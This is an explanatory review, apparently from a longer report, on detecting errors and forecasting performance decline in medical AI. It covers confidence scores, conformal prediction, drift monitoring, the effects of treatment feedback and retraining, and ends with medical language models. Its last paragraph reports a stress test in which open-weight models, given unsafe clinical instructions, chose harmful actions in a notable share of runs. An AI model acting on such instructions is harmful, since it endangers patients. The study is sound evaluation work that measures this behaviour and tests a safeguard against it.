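*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) compared nine scores for detecting wrong predictions on six collections of medical images, including chest X-rays, retinal photographs and breast ultrasound. None of the more elaborate scores consistently beat plain confidence. Ensembles made fewer errors than single models but were not consistently better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Error detection was well above chance on all six, with AUROCs over 0.75. But on most of them,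 a threshold that deferred 20% of the correct predictions still missed a large share of the errors.

A model's plain confidence can detect errors even when it is far too high, because only the order of the cases matters, as with the halved risks in the first section. Bernhardt and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model and an overconfident one that gave identical answers, and confidence detected errors with an AUROC of 0.82 in both.

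*Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) added changes of clinic, equipment and disease type. The table lists AURCs in percent for plain confidence, confidence averaged over repeated runs with dropout, and ConfidNet, a small network trained to predict errors.

| Task | Test images | Plain confidence | Dropout | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
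| Chest X-rays | Same sources as training | 15.3 | 14.9 | 15.1 |
| Chest X-rays | Another collection | 23.1 | 22.1 | 22.8 |
| Lung nodules | Same source | 6.7 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Lung nodules | New kinds of nodule | 12.1 | 11.5 | 15.7 |
| Cells under a microscope | Same batches | 13.3 | 12.6 | 21.9 |
| Cells under a microscope | New batches | 32.4 | 31.8 | 61.9 |
| Skin lesions | Same sources | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
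| Skin lesions | Another clinic | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Skin lesions | New kinds of lesion | 49.3 | 49.3 | 51.1 |

Dropout helped slightly on three of the tasks. ConfidNet did much worse than plain confidence on the new nodules and the cells. For new kinds of skin lesion, at least 45% of accepted answers were wrong on average with each of the nine scores in the study.

The best method for flagging likely errors also varied between clinics. One method did better than all the others on skin images from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center but poorly on images from a hospital in Barcelona. A hospital therefore can't safely choose a method just because it worked well somewhere else.

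A more elaborate score is worthwhile for segmentation, in which a model outlines an organ or tumour. The model gives a confidence for every pixel, and these have to be combined into one score for the whole scan. Averaging, the obvious method, can give a large organ a bad score because its edge is long and the model is usually uncertain about pixels along the edge.

Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, tested alternatives on six datasets covering the brain, heart, prostate, lung and kidney. The average from a single network was clearly better than a random order on only two of them. The best method overall was to train five networks, average the overlap (the Dice score) between their outlines across all ten pairs, and flag scans with low overlap for review. On the kidney tumours and COVID-19 lesions,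 the gain over the single-network average could exceed 0.1 in Dice score, averaged over all thresholds. Part of this gain comes from the ensemble also drawing better outlines. Repeated runs of one network with dropout came a close second, which matters for hospitals because a vendor is unlikely to supply five networks.

Newer comparisons of classifiers are few, but they agree with the older ones. In a single run on a classifier of everyday pictures, *ShiftGuard* (2026) found that combining confidence with distance from the training data detected errors less well than confidence alone. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) also concludes that elaborate scores rarely do better, but it relies on earlier evaluations. Plain confidence is still the baseline for classification, and a vendor offering a more complicated score should be able to show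 that it does better on the hospital's own cases.

### Unusual inputs and wrong predictions

Distance scores measure how unusual an input is. People often treat out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means finding unusual inputs, as a way to find errors. Zenk and colleagues tested one distance score on both tasks. It was the best on most datasets at recognising scans from a different source, but it was not among the best at finding bad outlines.

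An input can be unusual without causing an error. Every scan from a scanner make that was absent from the training data is unusual, yet the models in the benchmark outlined some of the shifted scans well. A flag based on distance from the training data could send every scan from that make for review.

The opposite case, a wrong prediction that goes unflagged, is more dangerous. The kidney tumour scans in the benchmark came from the same collection as the training scans, with no deliberate shift. In one benchmark scan, all five networks in the ensemble made the same mistake, marking masses outside the kidneys and an additional kidney. Neither distance from the training data nor disagreement between the networks is likely to reveal such an error. The most common mistakes in *ShiftGuard*, dogs labelled as cats and cats as dogs, are probably similar, because pictures of dogs and cats are not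 unusual.

Unusual inputs tend to produce more errors. In *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (2025), classifiers of fetal ultrasound images lost accuracy on scans from other sites. A distance score can therefore indicate that a hospital's images as a group differ from the training data, and it may catch inputs the model should never have received, such as a knee X-ray sent to a chest model. It is less reliable for identifying which of the hospital's own chest X-rays the model has misread.

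### Predicting errors from a model's internal concepts

*Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"* (Ma, Peng and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of error inside the network instead of in its output. The models studied outline prostate and pancreatic cancers, and an outline counts as a failure if its overlap with the expert's is at or below a set limit.

The first step was to train sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express the activity in one layer of the model as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each of six layers got its own list of 1,536 features, which the paper calls concepts. Some concepts matched regions such as the outer zone of the prostate or a tumour, and two radiologists agreed with the labels for a selection of these. In failed cases, fewer concepts were active and their activity was weaker. For example, a concept associated with tumours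 was strongly active in one successful case and barely active in a failed one.

The researchers then trained a classifier on PI-CAI, a collection of prostate scans from three Dutch centres, to predict failures from all the concepts together. They tested it without further training on 158 scans from another collection, Prostate158. Its AUROC was 0.736, while the AUROCs of four scores based on the model's output ranged from 0.480 to 0.531, close to guessing.

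This is a real advantage on new data, but the comparison favoured the classifier, which had learned from labelled failures, while the output-based scores had no training. Those scores also resemble the single-network average that did badly in Zenk's benchmark, and the study did not include an ensemble. Zenk and colleagues had trained a simpler error predictor on five features, including the size of the outline and the average confidence inside it. It improved on the plain average for most datasets but failed badly on the prostate scans, possibly because it had only 26 training patients. Training the same classifier on output features like these would have shown how much the internal concepts add.

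The flag would also create a lot of work, because a threshold that caught 95% of the failures on Prostate158 would also flag 64% of the good outlines. This assumes the usual definition of the measure that Ma and colleagues report, which their wording reverses. The concepts may be more useful for explaining known failures, since they can indicate which part of the image the model misread. But Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their method only shows which concepts occur together with failures, not which ones cause them.

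### Unreliable risk scores

Risk scores need a different approach, because a patient's death doesn't make a predicted risk of 10% wrong. *Identifying unreliable predictions in clinical risk models* (Myers, Ng and colleagues, 2020) compares each prediction with a second estimate made from the same training data. It tests this method on the GRACE score, which estimates the risk of dying within six months of a heart attack or a related emergency.

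Their method doesn't need the original patient records, only averages and similar statistics for the patients who died and for those who survived. From these, a computer simulates large numbers of both kinds of patient, calculates everyone's GRACE risk, and counts how often each value occurs in the two groups. Suppose that a predicted risk of 20% is six times as common among the simulated patients who died. In the development data, 7.5% of patients died, so Bayes' rule gives a second estimate of

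(6 × 0.075) / (6 × 0.075 + 0.925) = 33%

The unreliability score, U, is the difference between the two estimates, which is 0.13 here. Myers and colleagues advise caution when U is above 0.11, as it is for the least reliable 1% of GRACE predictions.

In that 1%, the GRACE score underestimated the risk of death. *Toward Clinically Useful AI*, the researchers' own summary, reports that its performance was close to random guessing for these patients and as good as published for everyone else. The researchers also tried the trust score, which compares a patient's distances from the training patients who had each outcome, but GRACE ranked the 1% of patients with the lowest trust scores about as well as the rest.

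The near-random ranking is weaker evidence than it seems. As the formula is written, two patients with the same GRACE risk always get the same U, however else they differ. The method therefore flags patients within certain ranges of predicted risk, and even a good model ranks patients poorly when their predicted risks are nearly equal. The trust score doesn't confine patients to such ranges, so the comparison may favour U. The underestimated deaths are better evidence that the flagged predictions were faulty.

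A low U doesn't mean a prediction is safe to trust either, because both estimates can agree and be equally uninformative if the recorded characteristics don't distinguish patients who will die from those who will survive. All the patients also came from one international registry, so the study can't show whether U would identify unreliable predictions at a hospital with different patients.

### Thresholds at another hospital

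A threshold for flagging predictions that works at one hospital may let through far too many errors at another. *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026) set a confidence threshold for photographs of the retina so that 95% of the accepted answers would be right, then applied it unchanged to two outside collections, JSIEC and RFMiD.

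| Images | Accepted per 1,000 | Accuracy of accepted answers | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original source | 880 | 94.7% | 47 |
| JSIEC | 670 | 85.0% | 100 |
| RFMiD | 590 | 66.5% | 198 |

The model's confidence fell on the outside images, so the threshold deferred more of them, but still far too few. A hospital can use the share of cases that pass the threshold as an early warning, because measuring it requires no labels. A drop from 88% to 59% is a good reason to distrust the promised 95%.

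*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) shows that uncertainty can become worse at flagging errors as the model becomes less accurate. It added noise and blur to medical images and measured how well uncertainty identified the wrong pixels. Under the strongest change, the Dice score fell from 0.764 to 0.186 and the AUROC for finding wrong pixels fell from 0.765 to 0.655. Flagging was still better than chance, but deferring the most uncertain pixels achieved little because most of the pixels were wrong. The paper recommends flagging whole images once the AUROC drops below about 0.70. A hospital would need some labelled images to detect that drop.

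### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way of setting the threshold that comes with a mathematical guarantee. It produces a set of possible outcomes for each patient, and the guarantee concerns coverage, which here means how often the set contains the true outcome. (In selective prediction, coverage is the share of cases left to the model.)

Suppose a hospital wants 90% coverage for the ward score and has 99 patients with known outcomes whom the developers didn't use for training. It would proceed as follows:

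1. For each of the 99, subtract the probability the model gave to the true outcome from 1. A patient with a predicted risk of 80% scores 0.2 if they went to intensive care and 0.8 if they didn't.
2. Sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest as the threshold, *q*. Say it is 0.7.
3. For a new patient, include every outcome that would score 0.7 or less, which means every outcome with a probability of at least 30%.

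A patient with a predicted risk of 10% gets the set "no intensive care", and one with a risk of 85% gets "intensive care". A patient with a risk of 50% gets a set containing both, so staff would have to judge the case themselves. If *q* were 0.4, the same patient would get an empty set, and the hospital would need a rule for empty sets too. For *n* held-out patients and a target of 1 − α, the threshold is the *r*th smallest result, where *r* is (*n* + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

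The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that the new patient could just as well have been any of the 99. The new patient's result is then equally likely to take any of 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. *Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (2026) notes that the guarantee needs no other assumption. It holds even if the model is poor, though a poor model will produce many sets that contain both outcomes.

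Patients at another hospital are usually not exchangeable with the 99. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025), coverage met its target on tissue slides from the original sources but missed it on slides from a different source. A change in how common the disease is can lower coverage by itself. If the sets cover 95% of healthy patients and 45% of sick ones, overall coverage is 90% where one patient in ten is sick, but 80% where three in ten are.

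The loss of coverage can be much larger. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models for chronic kidney disease with a target coverage of 90%. Four of them met the target on patients from the original dataset, but on a small set of intensive-care records, all five covered only 21% to 25%. Choosing between the two possible answers by coin toss would have covered about 50%. The intensive-care records were chosen as a stress test, so the result doesn't show how far coverage would fall at a typical hospital.

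Even when the assumption holds, coverage is an average, partly over the possible choices of held-out patients. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) objects that a hospital has only one held-out set, which may be an unlucky one. With 99 held-out patients and a target of 90%, about 6% of possible sets would result in a true coverage below 85%. A larger set reduces this risk.

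More seriously, good average coverage can hide poor coverage of the patients who matter most. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) predicts deaths in intensive care using 106,488 records from 82 American hospitals. It sets thresholds at some hospitals and tests them at others. One model's overall coverage was 89.5%, almost exactly on target, but only 16.1% of the patients who died had a prediction set that included death. Fewer than 11% of patients died, so a method that predicted "survives" for everyone would have covered at least 89% of all patients.

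The figure for deaths depended heavily on the scale of the predicted risks. Multiplying every patient's predicted odds of death by four raised the figure to 59.3%, and dividing the odds by four lowered it to 2.4%. Neither change affected the ranking of patients, and overall coverage stayed between 89.4% and 89.6%.

Averaging over hospitals causes a similar problem. If coverage is 85% at one hospital and 95% at another of the same size, the combined figure meets a 90% target exactly. A study by You and colleagues tested separate thresholds for patients with and without a particular measurement. This brought coverage in both groups closer to the target when the hospitals were pooled, but the benefit shrank for all three models when each hospital was assessed separately.

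Setting separate thresholds for each outcome and level of risk repaired the coverage of deaths. The prediction sets then included "dies" for 90.8% of the patients who died. But 63.7% of all patients got a set containing both "dies" and "survives", so staff would have to judge those cases without help from the model.

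## Predicting when performance will decline

A threshold that works for last year's patients may not work for next year's, because hospitals keep changing. According to *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (2026), a narrative review, the data that medical AI learns from are likely to change over time, which can affect performance. A hospital that relies on a model therefore needs to know when and how quickly the model's performance will drop.

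### Changes with a date and changes without one

Some changes take effect in a day and others over years. The table lists common ones, with what a forecaster can find out beforehand.

| Change | How quickly it arrives | What a forecaster can know in advance |
|---|---|---|
| New scanner or laboratory analyser | In a day | Installation date |
| New record system | In a day | Date the hospital switches over |
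| New coding rule | In a day | Date the rule takes effect |
| New ward or clinic | In a day | Opening date and expected patients |
| Epidemic | In days or weeks | Usually no date, though influenza has a season |
| Older or sicker patients | Over years | Recent trend in admissions |
| New treatment | Over months or years | Trial results and early prescribing figures |

When the date of a change that may affect performance is known, a stress test can estimate the size of the effect. Suppose the laboratory will switch to a new reporting system on 1 March, and a trial run shows that 40% of blood results will arrive after the ward score has run. In the earlier stress test, that share of late results lowered expected sensitivity from 75% to 65%. The hospital can forecast this drop for 1 March and either postpone the switch or run the score later in the day.

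If case mix is changing gradually, a forecaster can extend the recent trend. The model in the section on estimating accuracy was right for 95% of younger patients and 75% of older ones, and 20% of patients were older, so its overall accuracy was 91%. If the share of older patients rises by two percentage points a year, accuracy falls by 0.4 points a year and reaches 89% after five years. But if the hospital opens a ward for older people and their share jumps to 40%, accuracy drops to 87% at once. Both forecasts assume that accuracy within each age group stays the same.

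New treatments break that kind of assumption, because patients with the same inputs now have a different risk. Suppose a model correctly gives some patients a 40% risk, and a new drug prevents a quarter of these events. Once 80% of the patients take the drug, their average risk is 32%, and the model overestimates it by eight points. A forecaster could calculate this error from the drug's trial results and use prescribing records to estimate when it will occur.

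Nobody can predict when the next pandemic will start, but a hospital can prepare conditional forecasts. For example, it might predict that the sepsis model will raise too many alerts if a new virus fills the wards with feverish patients, and decide in advance who may switch the model off.

### What follow-up studies show about the rate

The two long follow-up studies in the first section, the Australian one and Kopanitsa's, both found that calibration worsened more than ranking. They describe past declines, and their figures would be hard to turn into a rate. For example, the Australian study's average over six years doesn't show whether the error grew steadily or jumped in one year.

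A simple extrapolation from Kopanitsa's early figures would have greatly overestimated the intensive-care model's later decline. The model's calibration slope was 1.01 at validation and 0.88 in the first six months of use, whose midpoint is month three. Extending a straight line through these two points gives a slope of about 0.4 to 0.5 for the rest of the study, whose midpoint was between months 12 and 15. The actual slope was 0.71. The forecast may be too low because part of the first drop came from moving the model into live use, which happens only once.

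A forecaster also has to separate the effect of time from other causes of decline. In *Identifying and evaluating barriers for the implementation of machine learning*, D'Hondt, Ashby and colleagues (2022) studied two intensive-care models and measured the loss of performance from drift over time separately from the losses caused by missing inputs, scarce data and a move to a different setting. The same comparison isn't possible for the haemorrhage models, because their later tests changed both the years and the hospitals.

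A hospital with eight years of records could test how well it can forecast a model's performance. It would train the model on the first two years, measure its performance in the third, record a forecast for the remaining five, and then compare the forecast with the model's actual performance. To be worth using, the forecast should at least be more accurate than assuming that performance will stay at its third-year level.

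### Effective treatment can look like decline

A model's measured performance can also fall because staff act on its predictions and prevent the outcomes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate under usual care. The model flags 100 patients, including 40 of the 50. Staff treat everyone it flags, which prevents half of the 40 deteriorations.

| | Without the extra treatment | As recorded after treatment |
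|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 10 of 900 | 10 of 900 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| AUROC of the flag | 0.87 | 0.79 |

The model is as good as before, and 20 patients have avoided deteriorating. But a monitoring report would show that the model's positive predictive value had halved, and the hospital might switch it off.

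The recorded outcomes alone aren't enough to tell whether the model has got worse. A second hospital would have exactly the same numbers in its records if only 30 of its 1,000 patients were going to deteriorate, the model flagged 100 patients including 20 of those 30, and the treatment did nothing. At that hospital, the model really would have a positive predictive value of 0.20.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this problem and proposed a correction in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. They first simulated staff treating more of the patients flagged by a published model. As treatment became more frequent and more effective, the measured AUROC fell sharply, although the model's predictions had not changed. In a further simulation, when the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points, measured sensitivity differed from its true value by about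 40%, and measured positive predictive value by about 65%.

Their correction starts from the model's effect on the overall rate of deterioration, which they call CE. In the example, the rate fell from 5% to 3%, so CE is −0.02. The corrected figures are

positive predictive value = measured value − CE / share of patients flagged
= 0.20 + 0.02 / 0.10 = 0.40

sensitivity = 1 − share of all patients who deteriorated unflagged / (measured rate of deterioration − CE)
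= 1 − 0.01 / (0.03 + 0.02) = 0.80

CE is hard to estimate because nobody sees what would have happened without the model. Comparing deterioration rates before and after deployment works only if nothing else changed. Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how much the treatment changes risk in the patients who receive it, and multiply this by the share of patients treated. They do this for the periods before and after deployment and take the difference. In the example, staff treated nobody before deployment and 10% of patients afterwards, and the treatment lowered those patients' risk by an average of 20 percentage points, so CE is −0.20 × 0.10 = −0.02.

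An error in the estimated treatment effect produces an equal error in the calculated positive predictive value. If the hospital believed that treatment lowered risk by 30 percentage points, it would calculate a value of 0.50 instead of 0.40, and if it believed the reduction was 10 points, it would calculate 0.30. A hospital that overestimates the effect of its treatment could overlook a real decline in the model's performance.

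Ansari and colleagues' estimates came close to the true figures in four simulated scenarios, but there they could also simulate the treatment effect. In a real hospital, the estimate relies on the hospital having recorded everything that influences both the decision to treat and the outcome. The method also allows only one prediction per patient, so it wouldn't yet suit a sepsis model that updates its score throughout a stay.

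A hospital could avoid the problem by hiding the model's output for a random sample of patients and measuring the model's performance on them. This gives accurate figures, but it becomes hard to defend once staff regard the model as part of normal care. Tracking patients' outcomes instead of the model's accuracy is easier, but outcomes may fail to improve because staff ignore the alerts or because no good treatment exists.

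The deterioration rate among unflagged patients needs no correction if the model affects care only through its flags, because these patients' outcomes are then the same as they would have been without it. In the example, 10 of the 900 unflagged patients deteriorate, or 1.1%. If the model's true sensitivity fell from 0.80 to 0.60 and it still flagged 100 patients, 20 unflagged patients would deteriorate, or 2.2%. A hospital could monitor this rate, although it would also rise if patients in general became sicker.

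Feedback may account for some of the decline that Kopanitsa reported. If staff responded to high scores and prevented transfers to intensive care, the calibration slope would also be below 1. Feedback can't explain the Australian result, because researchers ran that model on past visits.

Using a model can also make it look better than it is. This might happen with the second Epic model if its alerts prompt clinicians to place the orders that its definition of sepsis requires.

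### When a stable AUROC hides harm

A model can harm patients while its measured performance holds up or improves. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse outlook, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy, even though they needed it most because fast-growing tumours respond better to it.

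The following numbers are invented. Everyone received radiotherapy before the hospital adopted the model.

| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours: alive at six months | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Fast-growing tumours: alive at six months | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the AUROC rises because the difference between the two groups has grown. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would conclude that the model was doing well.

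Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that the AUROC can rise or fall when a model causes harm. The meaning of a change depends on whom staff treated before they had the model and whom they treat because of it.

| Whom staff treat under the model | Whom they treated before | AUROC rises | AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Everybody | Benefit | Harm |
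| Patients with a good outlook | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | Everybody | Harm | Benefit |

The ward example belongs in the first row, where a falling AUROC is good news. The radiotherapy example belongs in the last.

The proof covers a simple case with one yes-or-no characteristic, one treatment, and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. Real hospitals usually treat some patients in each group, so the table alone is not enough to judge a real model. Still, the proof shows that a forecast such as "AUROC will stay above 0.75" does not establish whether patients will benefit. In the numerical experiments, harmful models of this kind appeared with ordinary treatment effects, and for some of them AUROC rose by more than 0.1.

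They also showed that, in this setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has made no difference to outcomes. If staff change the treatment of patients with a 40% predicted risk and the treatment works, fewer than 40% should have the event. A loss of calibration can therefore be a sign of success. Its direction is a clue to whether the model helped or harmed patients, since flagged patients on the ward did better than predicted, while patients with fast-growing tumours did worse. However, a change in the patient population could have the same effect.

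### Retraining on patients the model has helped

The usual remedy for a declining model is to retrain it on recent patients. If staff have acted on its predictions, the recent records include patients who looked very ill but did not deteriorate. In the ward example, the flagged patients had a 40% risk of deteriorating, but only 20% did so in the new records. A model retrained on those records would predict a 20% risk for this group. If the ward reviews only patients above 30%, staff would stop reviewing them, and the share who deteriorate would return to 40%.

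Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, simulated this and two related problems using 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. In the first two simulations, they fixed sensitivity at 90% and measured specificity, the share of patients without the outcome whom the model does not flag.

| Simulated situation | Result |
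|---|---|
| Staff use a model that predicts death, and the hospital retrains it once | Specificity falls by 9% to 39% |
| The hospital uses a model for kidney injury, then builds one for death | Specificity of the new model is 8% to 15% lower |
| Staff use both models at the same time | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

These are relative losses. *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), the preprint of the same study, gives an example in which staff prevented only 5% of the deaths that the model had correctly predicted. After one retraining, specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27, a loss of 39%, and the AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.74.

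That is a surprisingly large loss from so few prevented deaths. It may be partly explained by the simulation's additional assumption that 1% of the patients the model correctly left unflagged would die of neglect. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients die. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 44%, the model flags 90 of them and correctly leaves 396 survivors unflagged. Preventing 5% of the flagged deaths changes four or five labels, and neglect changes about four more. Deaths among patients who look safe are especially damaging, because a model can catch them only by flagging many other patients who also look safe. Vaid and colleagues write that retraining harms a model even without neglect, but the 39% figure includes the effect of neglect.

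The size of the loss also varied between retrainings. Averaged over all retrainings at the same 5% level, specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48, a loss of 20%. When staff prevented half of the predicted deaths, specificity fell to 0.41. So the study supports predicting that retraining on such records will do harm, but not precisely how much.

In the second situation, preventing kidney injury also prevents some of the deaths that follow from it. The training data for the new model contained 1,074 deaths, 404 of them linked to a kidney injury. If staff prevented half of the kidney injuries that the first model correctly predicted, 185 of these deaths disappeared from the records. The new model's AUROC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, but its specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54, and a developer who didn't know about the first model would not know why.

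The result for two models used at the same time depends more on how the researchers set up the simulation. They assumed that when staff act on one model's prediction, the patient's condition changes and the other model's earlier prediction becomes invalid. Under this assumption, acting on 10% of correct alerts invalidated 118 of 23,053 kidney predictions, and acting on 75% invalidated 5,841. In practice, some treatments would hardly affect the other prediction, and a hospital can run both models again after each treatment.

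Vaid and colleagues tried two remedies for the problems with retraining. One gave the model an extra input showing whether staff had acted on an earlier prediction, and the other left patients out of the training data if staff had done so. Neither fully restored performance. Both require hospitals to record which predictions staff acted on, starting before the records are needed. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Girish Nadkarni, one of the senior researchers, said that people should not view predictive models as unreliable because of these findings.

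### Why alarms on the inputs are weak forecasts

Outcomes arrive late, so many monitoring systems compare new patients' inputs with the training data and raise an alarm when they differ. Such an alarm can come before any measured loss of accuracy, but it doesn't reliably predict one, because inputs often change without making the model worse.

Suppose a hospital monitors a model for 100 months, and its accuracy falls in five of them. The alarm goes off in four of those five months, but also in 38 of the other 95. Only four of the 42 alarms, about one in ten, coincide with a real drop in accuracy, so staff would probably start ignoring them.

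Medical data suggest that false alarms would be common. Every pair of intensive-care datasets compared in the first section differed in so many inputs that an alarm triggered by a change in any single input would have gone off every time. Unusual inputs also don't always reduce accuracy, as the Spanish chest X-rays in Halimi's study showed.

The alarm can also fail to go off when the model's accuracy falls, for example after a maternity unit starts measuring blood loss or doctors adopt a treatment that isn't among the model's inputs.

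An alarm for a sudden increase in missing blood results is especially useful because the increase has an obvious cause that staff can investigate the same day. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests monitoring an outcome that arrives sooner than the one the model predicts. For example, a hospital using a model of 30-day survival could check how well the model predicts survival at five days. This shortens the wait, but the model might get worse at predicting later deaths while still predicting early ones well.

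An input alarm is best treated as a reason to collect labels. When it goes off, the hospital can review a random sample of recent cases to find out whether accuracy has changed.

### PRECISE-AI

The United States government's Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) has started a research programme on models whose performance declines, called PRECISE-AI (Performance and Reliability Evaluation for Continuous Modifications and Useability of Artificial Intelligence). ARPA-H says it set up the programme because models may degrade when clinical operations, data collection, patients or computer systems change, and this is hard to monitor with current manual methods. The agency also states, without giving figures, that no clinical AI model now receives regular testing during use and that hospitals mainly depend on doctors noticing that something is wrong.

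The programme has five parts. Research teams are to establish the best available "ground truth" about each patient, monitor models and correct them automatically, communicate uncertainty to clinicians, and share data between institutions, while an independent team checks the results. JD Supra reported that responses to the draft call for proposals were due on 15 January 2025, and by January 2026 ARPA-H listed the call as closed.

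PRECISE-AI aims to detect and repair declines in performance, ideally without human oversight, rather than predict when they will happen. If its teams published the cause, date and size of each decline they find, forecasters would have much better data to start from.

Automatic correction will be harder for models that predict deterioration than for models that read scans. ARPA-H describes the ground truth as the best estimate of a patient's diagnosis, which suits a model that reads scans because treating a tumour later doesn't change whether it was on the scan. For a model that predicts deterioration, the relevant truth is what would have happened without treatment, which a review of the records can't establish with certainty. A system that corrected itself using recorded outcomes could repeat the retraining problem that Vaid and colleagues simulated.

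### AEGIS

Researchers at the Karolinska Institute in Sweden have proposed fixed rules for deciding when a model needs attention. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, first described them in a preprint in March, and according to Newsbeast's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στα νοσοκομεία*, the journal *npj Digital Medicine* published the study on 13 October 2026. Farhad Abtahi, one of the researchers, told Newsbeast that most medical AI devices are locked after approval, so every improvement requires retraining and validation. (Regulators let manufacturers agree some changes in advance, and AEGIS is meant to put such agreements into practice.)

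AEGIS keeps three sets of patients. The training set grows with each update, the "golden" set stays fixed so that every version is tested on the same patients, and the "drifting" set contains the newest patients. After each retraining, the software makes one decision about the new version and a separate one about the version already in use.

| Output | Example of what triggers it |
|---|---|
| Reject the new version | Any safety measure is below its minimum |
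| Send it for clinical review | It is only just above the minimum, or too far below a fixed reference |
| Approve it with extra monitoring | The inputs have drifted slightly, or a combined score that includes fairness is too low |
| Approve it | It passes every check |
| Raise an alarm about the version in use | Its performance on new patients is too low or has dropped too far, or the inputs have drifted a lot |

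The manufacturer has to set the limits beforehand, which prevents anyone from moving them after seeing the results. The limits in the paper are only illustrations.

In the preprint, Afdideh and colleagues tested AEGIS on sepsis prediction with 11 successive versions of a model, numbered 0 to 10. The rules approved versions 0 to 5. Version 6 received conditional approval because of slight drift between sites, and version 7 went to clinical review because its performance had fallen too far below the reference. The rules approved versions 8 and 9 but raised an alarm at version 8 because the inputs had changed a lot. They rejected version 10, whose sensitivity of 0.428 was below the minimum of 0.65, and raised another alarm about the version in use.

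Afdideh and colleagues conclude that AEGIS consistently detected drift before performance visibly declined. Their results give this some support, since slight drift at version 6 came just before the poor result at version 7. But after much larger drift at version 8, version 9 passed every check, and version 10 was rejected. Two episodes in a single simulation are too few to show how often drift leads to a loss of accuracy, or how long the loss takes to appear. The rejected version was also newly retrained, so its rejection doesn't show that an unchanged model would have declined in the same way.

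The simulation used existing patient records, so no doctor could act on the predictions. In live use, one of the alarm rules compares the model's results on new patients with its earlier results on the golden set. If the ward in the example applied that rule to positive predictive value, successful treatment could set off the alarm by lowering the value from 0.40 to 0.20. The hospital would need to correct its figures for the effect of treatment before applying the rule.

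## Predicting the failures of medical language models

The versions that AEGIS compares all take the same kind of record and return the same kind of prediction, but a medical language model takes any text a user types and replies in prose. Its developer may also replace it within months. Anyone forecasting its failures first has to decide which questions to test, what counts as a wrong answer and how long the results will stay valid.

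### What free text changes

A patient can describe the same chest pain in thousands of ways, forget to mention diabetes, or add a friend's opinion. No test set covers all these variations, and developers have no short list of inputs to reweight when the model moves to a new hospital.

Free text also has no single label, since one reply might name the right illness, recommend waiting too long and overlook a drug interaction. Developers have often avoided this problem by using multiple-choice exam questions, but those scores are fragile. Stanford Medicine (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers changed the correct option to "none of the other answers". The medical reasoning required stayed the same, but accuracy dropped sharply across leading models, in some cases by more than a third. In other studies, models performed worse when they had to ask follow-up questions or work with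 incomplete information, as they would with a real patient.

A new version of a model can be better on average and still fail on cases the old version handled well. Suppose the old version gives dangerous advice in 20 of 200 test cases and the new one in 12. If the old version handled seven of those 12 well, staff who had learned its weaknesses would not expect those seven failures. A hospital can find them by keeping its test cases and comparing the two versions case by case.

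### Answers that vary between runs

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same question can get a safe answer one time and a harmful one the next. In an older study of ChatGPT 4, *Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage*, researchers ran nine prompts on 391 simulated patients ten times each. This design let them measure separately how much the answers varied when a prompt was repeated and when it was reworded. A hospital needs to know about both, because its staff won't all use the same words.

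A Mount Sinai-led team measured the first kind on a much larger scale in 2026. According to Market Business News, the researchers gave 20 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) unsafe clinical instructions and asked them to choose between harmful and safe actions. Without a safeguard, the models chose a harmful action 16.6% of the time. A brief reminder to verify the request or pass it to someone else lowered this to 10.1%, and 19 of the 20 models improved. The team also compared matched groups of ten runs. In 80.4% of the groups, all ten responses fell into the same category, while some of the other groups included both safe and harmful responses.

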